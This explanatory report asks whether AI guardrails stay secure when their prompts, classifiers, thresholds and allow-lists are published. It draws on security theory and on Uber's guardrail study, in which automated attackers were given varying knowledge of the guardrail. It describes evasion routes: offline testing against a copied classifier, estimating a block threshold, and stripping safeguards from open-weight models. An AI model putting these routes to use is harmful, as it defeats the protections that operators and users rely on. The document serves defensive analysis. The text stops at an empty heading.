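# Can AI guardrails stay safe when their logic is public? Evidence from open-weight and open-source models

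## What is guardrail logic, and what does a public repository expose?

A guardrail is any measure that keeps an AI system from producing forbidden output or taking forbidden actions. Assistants built on large language models (programs that generate text from patterns learned in training) usually have several. Developers write standing instructions for the model, filter what users send and what the model sends back, train the model to decline harmful requests, and put ordinary software checks on any action the assistant attempts. Guardrail logic is the rules, prompts, lists, thresholds, code and classifiers that make up these measures. Most of it is stored in files, which developers tend to keep in a repository, a shared store that records every change. A repository can be private or open to anyone on the internet.

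Definitions of "guardrail" vary. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against malicious prompts, uses the word only for external checks that leave the model's weights unchanged. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. A broader definition also includes refusal training. It suits the question of public guardrails better, because refusal training is the only safeguard that is always included in a published model.

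Kerckhoffs's principle in computer security is that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except a replaceable key. Whether AI guardrails can meet that standard depends first on what a public repository exposes.

### One request through a travel assistant

Suppose a travel company runs an assistant that finds flights and hotels and changes bookings. The model is hosted, meaning it runs on the provider's machines and customers reach it only through a chat window. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a roughly similar production system at Uber, and one of the four assistants in the paper's test set handles travel. That assistant may deal with flights, hotels, restaurants and cars, but it must not share itineraries or personal IDs, or modify another user's booking.

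When a customer writes, "Move my Lisbon flight to Friday," the server places the system prompt, which is the model's standing instructions in plain text, ahead of that message. In NVIDIA's open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails, the main configuration file contains these kinds of instructions and the list of active checks, according to the *NeMo Guardrails Library Configuration Overview*. Nothing technical stops a developer from putting that file in a public repository.

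An input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, then labels the message as allowed or forbidden. Its logic includes the classifier's weights, the threshold above which it blocks, and often a written description of what counts as allowed. Uber's classifier is Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model whose weights anyone can download. It takes in the customer's message and lists of permitted and blocked intents, and returns a single token, allow or block. When Pal and colleagues gave the classifier only a generic description of each assistant, it caught 57.3 percent of requests outside the assistant's purpose. With a refined list of allowed intents, it caught 93.5 percent. With only a list of blocked intents, it caught 14.5 percent, because a list of known attacks doesn't describe what a travel assistant is for. The sentences that adapt Uber's public model to a particular assistant are stored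 in a company database.

If the message passes, the main model reads it and may decline to answer because of its refusal training. No file lists the rules behind that refusal, because the effect of the training is spread through the model's weights. A developer can publish the weights, but a reader who opens the file will see numbers rather than written rules.

To move the flight, the model has to call a tool, and ordinary program code should check whether the logged-in customer owns the booking. In NVIDIA's toolkit, such functions go in Python files in the configuration folder, and the *NeMo Guardrails* repository describes "execution rails" that check what goes into a tool and what comes out. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, says developers must not delegate authorization to the language model, whether through the prompt or otherwise.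 The permission code can be public while the customer records and login sessions it consults are stored elsewhere. This check matters because other guardrails can miss tool calls. Uber's guardrails examine the customer's message and the final reply, but not the tool calls in between.

An output classifier examines the reply before the customer sees it. It uses the same kinds of files as the input side, with separate lists. An output check can reject a reply or alter it, for example by removing personal data.

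The server also writes a log. For every interaction, Uber records the decision, the assistant involved, the policy version, the delay and the outcome. The log settings can be public too. NVIDIA's *Configuring YAML File* shows the tracing switch and the log file's path in the same configuration file as the other settings. The log itself stays on the server, as does account review, in which staff or software look for customers who keep hitting the filters and suspend them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists customer checks, misuse monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies among the measures a developer can take because all traffic passes through its own interface. A company could publish its review criteria, but its ability to close an account comes from running the service and can't be put in a repository.

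### What the repository holds

The travel company's repository might contain the following.

| Item | Guardrail logic in it | What a stranger could do with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Scope, tone, forbidden topics | Read the rules; try them with some other model |
| List of allowed requests | What counts as a travel request | Read it; combine it with the matching classifier |
| Classifier weights | The learned boundary between allowed and forbidden | Run the classifier privately; alter the private copy |
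| Blocking threshold | The score at which a message is blocked | Make a private copy behave like the live one |
| Test prompts | Examples of what should pass and what should fail | See what the developers checked, and guess at what they did not |
| Permission code | Who may change which booking | Look for mistakes; run it on invented data |
| Credentials | None | Log in as the company |

Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, are not part of the guardrail logic, but they do end up in these files. OWASP describes an attack scenario in which a system prompt contains the login details for a tool. Anyone who obtains that prompt can use the login elsewhere without getting past any guardrail.

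Publishing labelled test prompts partly reveals the rules behind the labels, even where those rules stay private. Uber's researchers released a test set of 2,180 messages and based every label on the same written list of allowed intents that the guardrail under test uses. For live policies, Uber keeps the examples that prompted a change separate from the held-out examples that validate it.

### Reading, testing offline and changing

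Publication can let an outsider do three things: read a safeguard to learn its rules, test any number of messages against an offline copy where the operator cannot see them, and change or remove the safeguard in the system that produces the answer. People who argue about "transparent guardrails" often treat these abilities as one, but which of them an outsider gains depends on what was published.

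Publishing a hosted assistant's system prompt lets strangers read it, but this reveals less than one might expect because, according to OWASP, attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions just by using the system. Strangers can also test the prompt on another model, but this is a weak test because that model may respond differently. They can't change the assistant by editing a downloaded copy of the prompt, because the running copy is on the company's server. They can propose an edit to a public repository, but it reaches customers only if someone at the company accepts and deploys it. At Uber, a human reviewer has to approve every policy before activation.

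A published prompt is evidence, and sometimes good evidence, about the running system, but a reader cannot assume that the two match. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began publishing the system prompts of its chat products in August 2024 (Willison, *Anthropic Release Notes*, 2024). Its current page, *System prompts*, gives one version of the core prompt for current models. Some chats with web search turned off use that version, but other chats run on versions that the company does not publish.

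A published classifier differs because outsiders can run it. In September 2026, the software company Red Hat published a tutorial, *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails*, for developers who want to test a guardrail before deploying it. The setup runs on a laptop without a graphics processor or a cloud account. The software downloads a 200-million-parameter classifier from a public hub, the configuration file supplies the threshold and the labels to block, and each check takes about 90 milliseconds. The author judged the classifier right on 12 of 13 sample messages. Testing locally is good engineering practice. It also shows how little an outsider would need to test messages against a live service's guardrail if the service used the same classifier and a public configuration. At that speed, one laptop could check about 40,000 messages an hour, none of which would appear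 in the operator's log.

This way, the outsider learns only how to get past the classifier. The main model may still refuse or the output check block the answer, and the permission code works the same however the request is worded. Wang and colleagues therefore separately measure the share of malicious attempts that a guardrail lets through and the share that also get a harmful answer from the model behind it. The private copy also gives the outsider no control over the classifier on the company's server.

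Publishing the weights of the main model gives all three powers. Anyone who downloads it can run it with no classifier, no permission code and no log. Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for a user who has the model. Users can also alter the refusal training in the weights. Suppose the travel company built its assistant on an open-weight model. A stranger could strip the safeguards from a private copy, but that copy could not rebook anyone's flight because it has no connection to the company's booking system. The stranger could use the model's own abilities without restraint and test messages on the copy before sending them to the hosted version. That testing is the larger worry for a travel assistant, while the unrestrained copy would be the larger worry for a model with knowledge of, say, dangerous pathogens.

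### Open weights, open source and kinds of access

An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. "Open source" is a stricter term. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires that anyone be able to study and modify the system without asking for further permission. It does not equate training data with source code, but any model or weights called open source must come with the code that produced the parameters and information about the data. This difference matters particularly for refusal training, because an outsider who has only the weights can test and change the refusals but has little to read, while the training code and an account of the data would also let them study how the developer produced those refusals.

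An "open-source assistant" may still rely on a closed model. For example, the travel company could release all its own code under an open licence while that code sends every message to a model on another firm's servers.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses security researchers' terms to describe what an outside auditor can access. Black-box access means sending inputs and analysing outputs, as any customer can. White-box access covers the weights, the network's internal activity, the gradients (which show how a small change in the input or the weights would shift the output) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the inner workings. The paper adds a fourth category, "outside-the-box" access, which covers materials such as source code, documentation, training data and the findings of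 internal tests.

Under this scheme, a public repository behind a hosted assistant gives outside-the-box access to the system and black-box access to the main model. It gives white-box access only to parts whose weights are in the repository or freely available. This is still more access than the chat window gives. Casper and colleagues point out that people with only black-box access cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system, and publishing the filter removes that obstacle. They want auditors to have more access because white-box methods find failures more efficiently, though the same methods could also help an attacker.

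Uber's results apply to black-box attacks. Pal and colleagues assume a malicious customer who can send unlimited queries but has never seen the system prompt or the internal workings. Their reported overall accuracy of 95.9 percent is a fair measure of the guardrail against that customer, but it doesn't show how well the guardrail would perform against someone who had studied the lists.

### Counting successful attacks

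Studies of guardrails mostly report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester writes ten test cases for the travel assistant, each a forbidden request such as asking for a stranger's itinerary, and tries each one 20 times. If eight of the 200 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 4 percent. The rate per test case is 40 percent if those eight successes are spread over four requests, but 10 percent if they all fall on one.

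Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relation. If each attempt on a test case succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success ($p = 0.01$), the chance of at least one success is about 18 percent after 20 attempts and about 98 percent after 392. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89 and 31 percent. The 89 percent figure used the best of 392 answers per test case, while the 31 percent figure used a single answer. According to a re-examination of the comparison, these results cannot show which method is more effective.

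Judging errors and poor test cases can also distort the measured failure rate. A person, or more often another model, has to judge whether each answer counts as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent because the judge errs in different directions. They also examined a set of 160 supposedly forbidden requests and found that only one of the ten in the political activities category clearly broke the policy it was meant to break.

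For public guardrails, $K$ is the most important quantity. A customer who makes 392 attempts through the chat window leaves 392 log entries and probably loses the account. Someone with a copy of the classifier can make the same attempts privately and send the live service only the message that worked. The formula is at best a rough guide to this second case. It fits a model whose answers to the same prompt vary, but a classifier with a fixed threshold will normally give the same verdict on the same text. The outsider therefore needs a new wording for each attempt, and the attempts are no longer independent.

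## What does computer security say about relying on secrecy?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The one now called Kerckhoffs's principle held that an enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Armies lose equipment, and people who know how a cipher works sometimes change sides, so a cipher that depends on the enemy not knowing its design will eventually fail. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as an assumption for designers to start from: "The enemy knows the system being used." Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) quote both versions in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, which compares security researchers' long argument over openness with the newer one about AI.

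*Don't be afraid to code in the open* (2017), a post from Britain's Government Digital Service, gives the example of a padlock, which stays secure even though everyone knows how it works, because opening it takes the key. A modern cipher's key is a random number, often 128 bits long, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Its owner can replace a leaked key in moments, whereas changing the design means changing every copy of the software. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore allows secrets, provided they are small, hard to guess and easy to change.

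### Which secrets are legitimate?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) applies this idea to machine learning. It is a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. According to the paper, a defender may rely on keeping something secret from an attacker only if the secret is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system.

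Little in the travel company's repository is both hard for outsiders to discover and easy to replace. A login key is both. The company can rewrite its system prompt in minutes but, as OWASP points out, users can infer many of its rules. The blocking threshold is a single number, which an outsider with a matching copy of the classifier could estimate by seeing which messages the live service blocks. The classifier's weights are harder to extract through a chat window but also slower to replace, because the company would have to train and test a new classifier. Refusal training in an open-weight model meets neither condition, because anyone can download the weights and the copies can't be recalled.

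That doesn't oblige the company to publish everything that fails the test. Hall and colleagues concede that if a developer builds a system with the best available protections and then declines to explain how it works, attackers may have a harder time, because they must first work out what they are facing. But they object to secrecy as the main protection. A developer can check whether a guardrail relies on secrecy in this way by imagining that the file leaks tomorrow. If the travel company's permission code leaks, a stranger still can't move someone else's flight. If the only thing protecting customers' itineraries is a sentence in the system prompt, the leak matters a great deal, and the design was already a problem before it.

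Secrecy also changes how developers behave. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who says that before researchers routinely published software bugs, companies denied the bugs existed and didn't bother to fix them, and customers bought the products because they knew no better. So a hidden system can start out slightly harder to attack but end up less secure, because nobody outside is pressing its owner to fix it.

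### Reasons for openness, and where AI differs

One of Hall and colleagues' three main reasons for openness is that it makes developers write down a threat model, a statement of which attackers a system can withstand and which it can't. They find that AI research is better at describing the attackers a system can withstand than the ones it can't. Uber's guardrail paper is a decent example of what they want because it states what its attacker does and doesn't know.

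They also argue that when more people examine a system, more people find its faults. The American standards institute NIST chooses cryptographic methods through public competitions. Each candidate's full description must be public, and researchers spend several rounds trying to break the candidates. Many companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Hiding a system doesn't remove its flaws or stop a malicious person from finding them. Hall and colleagues cite Schneier's caveat that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly.

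Their remaining reason is public trust. Most people can't evaluate an encryption scheme or an AI model, and often they can't avoid systems that use one, so they benefit when someone competent and independent can check those systems.

Scrutiny of anonymised data exposed weaknesses but could not undo earlier releases. Companies and public bodies had released supposedly anonymous records, including Netflix viewing histories, and researchers showed that they could identify people in them. Experts had voiced doubts earlier, but it took working demonstrations to change practice. Developers will likewise be unable to recall a guardrail component if its weakness comes to light after thousands of people have downloaded it.

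Hall and colleagues list several ways AI differs from computer security. A model's behavior depends on its training data, so developers can't always separate the system they might disclose from the private data they must protect. That makes it unclear whether a researcher who finds a flaw should tell the developer, the owner of the data or the people described in it. Trade-offs between privacy and performance are also harder to manage than similar trade-offs in security.

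For guardrails, the most important difference from computer security concerns metrics. AI developers optimise systems against measurable stand-ins for what they want, and Hall and colleagues list guardrails added after training as one place these stand-ins appear. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If a developer publishes the score that decides whether a message gets through, people will write messages to suit the score. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue in security research for the idea that full disclosure can make a system less useful for its purpose. They still favour openness about metrics, because outsiders can't properly analyse a system without seeing its metrics.

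### Who finds the flaw first?

All of this leaves open whether publication helps defenders more than attackers. Ross Anderson (2002), a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that under reasonable assumptions it helps both equally. He borrowed a result from the study of software reliability. In a large system with many bugs, the rate at which new failures appear after $t$ hours of testing is roughly $K/t$, where $K$ is a constant. Suppose that publishing the source makes bugs $\lambda$ times easier to find. The testers' $t$ hours now do the work of $\lambda t$, which leaves fewer bugs behind, but attackers also search $\lambda$ times faster. Their rate of success is

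$$\lambda \times \frac{K}{\lambda t} = \frac{K}{t},$$

exactly what it was before. For Anderson this was a starting point. Anyone who thinks openness favours one side has to identify what breaks the symmetry.

One likely asymmetry with guardrails is that the developer's own testers already have the files, so publication doesn't speed them up. Attackers gain the full factor $\lambda$, while the defence gains only what honest outsiders contribute. Park and Park study whether those outsiders take part and where they choose to look, and say theirs is the first game-theoretic treatment of the question.

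Park and Park imagine people searching systems for flaws. Good searchers report what they find so that the owner can fix it. Bad ones exploit it or sell it, and on average they gain more from a find. Open systems cost nothing to examine, while closed ones have a cost, $k$. Each searcher in the basic model picks one system or none. When several pick the same system, searcher $i$, with skill $s_i$, finds the flaw first with probability

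$$p_i=\frac{w(s_i)}{\sum_j w(s_j)},$$

where $w$ is a weight that rises with skill and the sum runs over everyone searching that system. Park and Park look for equilibria, meaning patterns of choice in which no searcher could do better by switching alone. They call a system more secure if good searchers are more likely, and bad searchers less likely, to get there first.

The following example illustrates the mechanism using the paper's two-searcher model with invented values. It assumes equally skilled searchers, whereas Park and Park let skill vary. Each searcher is bad with probability 0.3. A flaw is worth 10 to a bad searcher and 4 to a good one, and examining the closed system reduces a searcher's payoff by 3. If both pick the same system, each has an even chance of winning.

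Suppose that both searchers follow the same rule, and let $q$ be the chance that a bad searcher picks the closed system. Good searchers, it will turn out, all pick the open one. From a bad searcher's point of view, the rival is then in the closed system with probability $0.3q$, and the expected gains are

$$\text{closed: } 10(1-0.15q)-3, \qquad \text{open: } 10(0.5+0.15q).$$

These both equal 6 when $q=2/3$. If $q$ were smaller, the closed system would be the better choice and more bad searchers would move there, while fewer would if $q$ were larger. A good searcher expects 2.4 from the open system and 0.6 from the closed one, so stays with the open one.

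Each searcher therefore has a 0.2 probability of ending up in the closed system, and only bad ones do. The chance that at least one gets in is $1-0.8^2=0.36$. In the open system, a bad searcher gets in first with probability 0.12 and a good one with probability 0.84. The entry cost deters people who would report the flaw more than people who would use it.

The result depends heavily on the cost.

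| Cost of examining the closed system | Chance that a bad searcher picks it | Bad searcher first, closed system | Bad searcher first, open system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

At a cost of 6, a bad searcher who had the closed system to himself would net 4, while sharing the open system is worth 5. Nobody therefore tries the closed system, and secrecy is the better choice. Park and Park acknowledge this exception, which arises when the bad searcher's prize is less than twice the cost.

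The row for a cost of 4 fits their argument less well. Their two-searcher result measures the share of finders who are bad when somebody finds the flaw. The closed system still does worse on that measure, because everyone who finds its flaw is bad. But nobody looks at the closed system in 81 percent of cases, so a bad searcher finds its flaw slightly less often than the open system's. An owner who cares about how often attacks succeed would choose secrecy here. In this example, secrecy becomes the better choice for that owner at a cost of about 3.9.

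Park and Park's main theorem addresses this by assuming many searchers. With enough of them, somebody will almost certainly examine the closed system too, and the outcome then depends on the mix of good and bad searchers. The theorem also requires that bad searchers be clearly overrepresented among the most strongly motivated. Park and Park calculated cautious upper bounds on the number of searchers needed in a range of settings, assuming that a fifth were bad. The bounds ranged from an average of 6 searchers in the most favourable setting to 4,303 in the least favourable, where examining the closed system took a lot of resources, skill mattered a lot and good searchers were nearly as motivated as bad ones. A major commercial chatbot would easily attract enough searchers to meet most of these bounds, but a travel company's assistant might not.

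### Do guardrails fit the model?

When a good searcher finds a flaw first, the system becomes safer only if the owner then fixes it. Park and Park assume the owner does, and they leave everything after discovery out of their model. Even in ordinary software, the fix can be delayed. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw in Linux, the open-source operating system, that took a four-line change to fix. The maintainers corrected the stable versions in mid-October, but at the end of the month two major distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their products as vulnerable.

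Some guardrails are much easier to repair than others. A mistake in the permission code is an ordinary bug that a programmer can correct. To close a gap in the list of allowed requests, the developer has to rewrite a sentence and test again. To fix a weakness in refusal training, the developer has to retrain the model and check that it hasn't begun to refuse harmless requests, and if the weights are public, old copies keep the weakness. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI might be better compared with biosecurity than with computer security, because in both AI and biosecurity people may know about a vulnerability for a long time without being able to repair it.

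The basic model also assumes that each system has only one flaw, so whoever finds it first decides the outcome. Park and Park argue that their results extend to several flaws, with the searchers playing the game again after each discovery. That seems right about where searchers would go, but it does little to show how safe the system is after a good searcher has won a round. Linux has been open to inspection since the 1990s, and few programs have had more readers. Yet Hackaday reports that in October 2026 an automated search by OpenAI found 2,300 candidate bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, and that OpenAI reproduced 1,700 of them.

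A safety classifier is probably in a worse position than that, because its input is ordinary language and a request can be worded in countless ways. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 wordings of a forbidden request get past a filter, and honest testers report 500 of them, which the developer blocks. An attacker who independently finds one of the 10,000 still has a 95 percent chance that nobody has reported it. The developer does better if each report leads to a repair that covers a whole family of wordings. Uber's poor results with a list of blocked intents also suggest that blocking reported examples one by one is weak.

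Honest testers also have to examine what is published. In Park and Park's model, being "open" includes welcoming scrutiny as well as publishing files, for example by promising not to sue researchers who act in good faith or by paying for their reports. Hall and colleagues found that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to study their weaknesses, and that some developers have taken action against researchers over their findings. A company could publish its entire safety configuration and keep such terms. That would make finding flaws easier for attackers, who ignore terms of service, but keep it difficult for the people the model relies on to find them first.

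Two other assumptions in the model fit guardrails loosely. The first is that bad searchers generally want the prize more than good ones do, which is plausible for software flaws that can be worth a lot of money. But many people who try to get round a chatbot's filter want something trivial, and a small obstacle may put them off. For them, secrecy could work as it does in the bottom row of the table. Second, a hosted assistant is never very closed, because anyone can probe it through the chat window. Hiding the files makes an easy attack somewhat harder, and experiments on hidden and disclosed guardrails test how much harder.

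Park and Park expect AI tools to increase the number of people searching for flaws, and they note that developers are already struggling to keep up with reported bugs. They reason that honest searchers will become discouraged as their reports go unfixed, which would leave closed systems with an even larger share of malicious searchers and so strengthen the case against secrecy. This reasoning holds for who finds a flaw first, but an honest discovery protects no one if the flaw goes unfixed, so the advantage of openness also shrinks.

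### When a hidden defence works

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire examined what determines how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. His example of a useful secret is a pit covered with leaves. It works very well against the first attacker, but less well against the next if the first escapes or has friends watching. A hidden defence is therefore most useful when attacks are few, attackers learn little from each attempt and don't talk to one another, and the defender can change it. Swire thought that much of computer security doesn't meet these conditions, because attackers can repeatedly try a firewall or a popular program and share what they learn.

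A hosted assistant, too, fails most of the conditions under which secrecy helps a defender. Customers can send it message after message, learn something from each reply, and trade successful wordings online. It does meet one condition, because the company can change its defenses, such as a list or a threshold, overnight. Keeping guardrail rules secret therefore helps only briefly unless the company keeps changing them, and an open-weight developer can't change them in copies that people have already downloaded.

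The British government has long treated fraud-detection rules, which resemble guardrail rules, as a special case. Public bodies there generally have to publish the code they write, but *Making source code open and reusable* allows teams to keep some code closed for security reasons and gives code that protects against fraud as the example. Tech Monitor's *Open source code can strengthen security, says GDS* reports that the Government Digital Service advises keeping keys, fraud-detection algorithms and unannounced policy closed and opening the rest, including code that enforces security. The courts service, in HMCTS's *Coding in the open*, requires teams to close fraud-detection code temporarily in some circumstances. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, is stricter, and its *Open source code publishing policy* bars publication of both anti-fraud rules and security-enforcing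 functions.

Fraud detection is a close security analogue for a system that disclosure makes less useful, so Hall and colleagues go a little too far when they find no good one. Disclosure seems to weaken fraud detection because a fraudster controls much of what the rules examine. Someone who knows that claims above a certain amount trigger a check can claim slightly less. A safety classifier has the same weakness, because the attacker chooses the words it examines. The travel company's permission code checks who is logged in and who owns the booking, and knowing the rule doesn't help a stranger change either. Kerckhoffs's principle suits that kind of check very well. For classifiers and lists, it is still a sound warning against depending on secrecy, but it gives less assurance that publishing them will do no harm.

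### NHS England closes its repositories

In spring 2026 NHS England, the central organisation of England's health service, decided that keeping its code open had become too dangerous and told staff that all source code repositories must be private by default from 11 May. Teams had until 6 May to request an exemption, and a repository could stay public only with formal approval and an "explicit and exceptional need", according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*.

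The internal guidance gave AI as the reason. It said that public repositories could reveal source code, design decisions and configuration details, and that new models could take in and reason about large amounts of code. It named Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary while the organisation assessed the impact of such models. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026), a critical brief that carries recommendations from the advocacy group OpenUK, adds that the decision followed reports of vulnerabilities in NHS England's systems. The reports came from a programme that gave selected organisations defensive use of the model.

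Saif Abed, a health security consultant, told Digital Health News that the closure was a sensible temporary step, though he expected a published threat assessment and a funded plan to follow. Terence Eden, who used to lead open technology policy in the health service, urged people to write to their MPs in protest. The Government Digital Service and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology responded on 14 May with *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It did not mention NHS England, but it advised departments to keep code open by default and to justify each exception with a short threat model stating who the attacker is, what publication adds and how harm would follow.

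The two bodies accepted that access to source code can modestly reduce an attacker's uncertainty and speed up analysis, and that AI may enlarge this advantage. But they argued that the weakness itself and the owner's slowness in fixing it matter more, since attackers can also probe the running service. They warned that private repositories can make teams feel safe and treat repairs as less urgent. They also said that closing code after publication may achieve little, because others may have copied it.

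By 17 May independent researchers had archived the code from NHS England's closed repositories, according to Kimmich and John, who put the number of closed repositories at nearly 200 to over 850, depending on the source. Hackaday's *The Code The British Government Doesn’t Want You To See (Any More)* (2026) recounts that in August an outsider published a list of repositories removed by the wider British government, and that he had kept copies. Most of that code was miscellaneous and harmless. When Root.cz's *Britové se bojí Mythosu a mění pravidla pro veřejné repozitáře* covered the story in May, NHS England had given no end date for its temporary measure. In September critics were still waiting for an answer to a freedom of information request about how it reached the decision.

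Kimmich and John also argue that the closure will be useful only briefly, because downloadable models now match the cyber abilities of leading closed ones within four or five months. This is a good argument against treating the danger as temporary, but a weaker one against closure, since wider access to such tools also means more people could use the source code.

Better evidence on the wider question arrived in November. Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security company ControlPlane used ordinary Claude models on a laptop to examine 349 public codebases from 33 British public bodies. Infobae's *Un investigador usó IA de Anthropic para hallar más de 100 fallas* (2026) reports that he found more than 100 serious flaws, with problems in about two thirds of the codebases. In the worst case, the Planning Inspectorate, which handles land-use decisions, had left a working credential in a public repository.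 ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* reports that the credential gave access to the organisation's internal sites and staff files and stayed there for 18 months. The Inspectorate says it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of the report and found no data breach.

Both sides can use this case. An honest outsider found the flaws because the code was open, as Park and Park would predict. But a powerful credential had been in plain view for 18 months without any honest reader reporting it, so publication alone had not attracted enough careful readers. Nesbitt-Smith himself said the worst option was to close the repositories without first fixing the errors, because attackers probably already have copies and closure would draw attention to the weak points. The quick repair also fits the condition that Carlini and others set for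 a legitimate secret, because a credential is easy to replace. Once the Inspectorate had dealt with this one, the old copies were useless.

NHS England closed software code, and none of this evidence measured what happens when people can read an AI guardrail. Some of it still applies to guardrails. Credentials don't belong in a safety configuration, whether the repository is public or private. A developer who publishes a configuration and later hides it should assume that copies survive, and should therefore change the rules too. Hiding the files also doesn't fix a filter that customers can already bypass through the chat window.

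The general advice to stay open is harder to apply to guardrails. A software bug is a mistake, and fixing it normally doesn't make the software worse for users. A filter's errors come partly from where its developer sets the threshold, and a stricter threshold that blocks more forbidden requests will also block more legitimate ones. Some errors will therefore remain however many people report them, and publishing the threshold helps attackers find them. The British guidance also assumes that public repositories leave out security controls and thresholds where publication would make a system materially easier to exploit, and a guardrail configuration contains many such details.

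## How much does hiding a guardrail help, and for how long?

Hiding a guardrail helps its owner if attackers do worse without the hidden information, and the advantage lasts only until that information gets out. Suppose strangers get 10 of every 100 forbidden requests past the travel company's guardrail when they don't know its rules, and 15 when they do. Secrecy then stops five attacks in every hundred. If the rules leak after a week and the company can't change them, secrecy stops none after that.

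### Uber's test with informed attackers

The most direct measurement of this advantage is in an appendix to Pal and colleagues' October 2026 paper on Uber's guardrail. They gave automated attackers different amounts of information about the same guardrail and compared how often it stopped them.

The guardrail checks each message and reply against plain-language lists of what is allowed and what is blocked. A language model drafts the allowed list by reading the assistant's code, tools, system prompt and product requirements and working out what customers should be able to ask. The guardrail then runs on live traffic without blocking anything, and its developers add legitimate requests that the draft missed. The blocked list covers known attack techniques and, if the assistant's owner wants, harmless off-topic requests. Uber maintains the attack entries centrally, so one new entry protects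 every assistant.

Pal and colleagues tested the lists separately and together on 2,000 messages, about half of which were forbidden (attacks or off-subject requests).

| What the classifier had | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Forbidden messages let through | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 85.7% | 92.6% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| First allowed list | 93.2% | 96.8% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
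| Refined allowed list | 95.9% | 97.0% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Blocked list only | 71.2% | 87.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Refined allowed list and blocked list | 94.9% | 99.2% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

Adding the blocked list to the refined allowed list let through less than half as many forbidden messages but blocked more than twice as many legitimate ones. Pal and colleagues therefore prefer the allowed list alone. They refined it by studying the guardrail's mistakes on the same test, which could have inflated the result. But accuracy also rose, from 92.4 to 96.0 percent, when they scored each version on messages they hadn't used to write it.

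The researchers fixed all of these messages in advance, and they generated most of the attacks from templates because the AI model they asked to write them refused. A real attacker whose message was refused would try something else. In the appendix, six commercial models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, acted as attackers and had further turns if their first attempt failed. At the lowest level of knowledge, they knew the system's general architecture; at the middle level, the exact model behind the classifier and the structure of its prompt; and at the highest, the allowed lists word for word.

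The lists helped the attackers most. Attackers who already knew there was a guardrail gained nothing more from knowing the exact model. Even when the attackers had the lists, the guardrail blocked more than 85 percent of the attacks the most capable model wrote, and over 90 percent in every other scenario.

Pal and colleagues give only these bounds, which are consistent with either a small or a large effect. If the guardrail stopped 89 percent of attacks with the lists exposed and 91 percent with them hidden, hiding them helped very little. If the true figures were 86 and 98 percent, exposing the lists made attacks seven times as likely to succeed. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for ranking what to hide than for estimating how much hiding it helps.

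The attackers also refused to write between 17 and 71 percent of first attempts, which Pal and colleagues acknowledge as a notable limitation. The appendix doesn't specify whether they counted these refusals as attacks the guardrail stopped. If they did, the results make the guardrail look better than it is. For example, if an attacker plans 100 attacks, refuses to write 50 and gets 15 of the rest through, the guardrail would be credited with stopping 85 percent of the attacks, though it stopped only 70 percent of those it received.

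An automated attack's success can depend heavily on whether the model helping to write it refuses. *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a survey with its own experiments, ran one automated attack against one target and changed only the model that helped write the attack. Success ranged from 27 to 61 percent. The best result came from an older chat model that had little training to refuse and never declined. Two OpenAI models declined in 12 and 14 percent of cases and reached 44 and 42 percent. A determined attacker can choose a helper that doesn't refuse, so Uber's guardrail would probably do worse against such an attacker than it did in the appendix.

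Pal and colleagues consider the worst case, in which an attacker has the lists word for word, unlikely in practice. That is reasonable for a company that keeps the lists in an internal database. But anyone can read them in a public repository, so the worst case should be expected for a published guardrail.

They released the allowed lists for the four test assistants, which expose no live product, but withheld the production guardrail's prompt, citing security risks and proprietary details. Yet attackers who knew the structure of that prompt failed more than 90 percent of the time. This suggests that the allowed lists for live products are more sensitive than the prompt.

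### What outside attackers found

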